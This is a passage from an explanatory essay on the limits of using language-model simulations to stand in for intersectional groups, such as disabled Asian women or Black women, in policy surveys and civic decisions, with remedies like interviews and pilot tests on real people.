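The case for using model estimates is stronger for groups with no data at all. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens", models that represent people's preferences in civic processes. They could answer questions that no survey has asked, forecast votes on new proposals or fill gaps in participation. If nobody at a planning meeting would otherwise mention disabled Asian women, a rough simulation of their views might seem better than nothing.

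A language model's value as a proxy for a group depends on whether it represents that group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models often drop one of two stated identities. A proxy for disabled Asian women could therefore reflect the views of disabled people or of women in general, and nobody could tell without a poll.

A wrong estimate can also leave a group worse off than no estimate. If the housing agency had no figures for any group, it might divide its $200,000 in proportion to population, and Black women would get $25,000. If the agency uses the model's figures and funds only the group with the lowest one, Black women get nothing. An official who knows the data are missing may also go and collect some.

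For a group with no survey of its own, officials could add up the real figures for each single identity, where those exist, and label the result a guess. They could also ask a local organisation to find ten or fifteen members of the group to interview. The interviews would not produce a usable percentage, but they could reveal problems missing from every existing dataset. A simulation could suggest topics for the interviews.

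### Using simulation to draft questions

In *AI simulations of audience attitudes and policy preferences*, Wihbey and D'Alonzo reviewed research on silicon sampling for people who work in communications. They found it useful for early tasks such as refining a survey, but generally not a reliable substitute for human respondents, especially in policy settings. They recommend using AI to help improve the research design while people still answer the questions.

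Testing draft survey questions on simulated respondents is the easiest use to defend, because an agency can correct a mistake in a draft before it affects a decision. For example, the simulated answers might show that a question about insulation grants is confusing, and the agency could rewrite it before the real survey.

The real survey would not correct every mistake, however. Suppose the agency asks simulated Black women why they might oppose the scheme, and turns their answers into three survey options: cost, disruption and distrust of contractors. If many real Black women object because their landlords would have to apply, the survey will have no option for that. These women will choose the nearest answer or skip the question, and nothing in the published percentages will show that an option was missing.

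An agency can reduce this risk cheaply by adding an open "other" box and testing the draft on a few real people from each group that matters to the decision. If 20% of Black women share the objection about landlords, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen women would have it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Ten women are far too few to estimate support, but they would probably be enough to show the agency which answer its draft left out.
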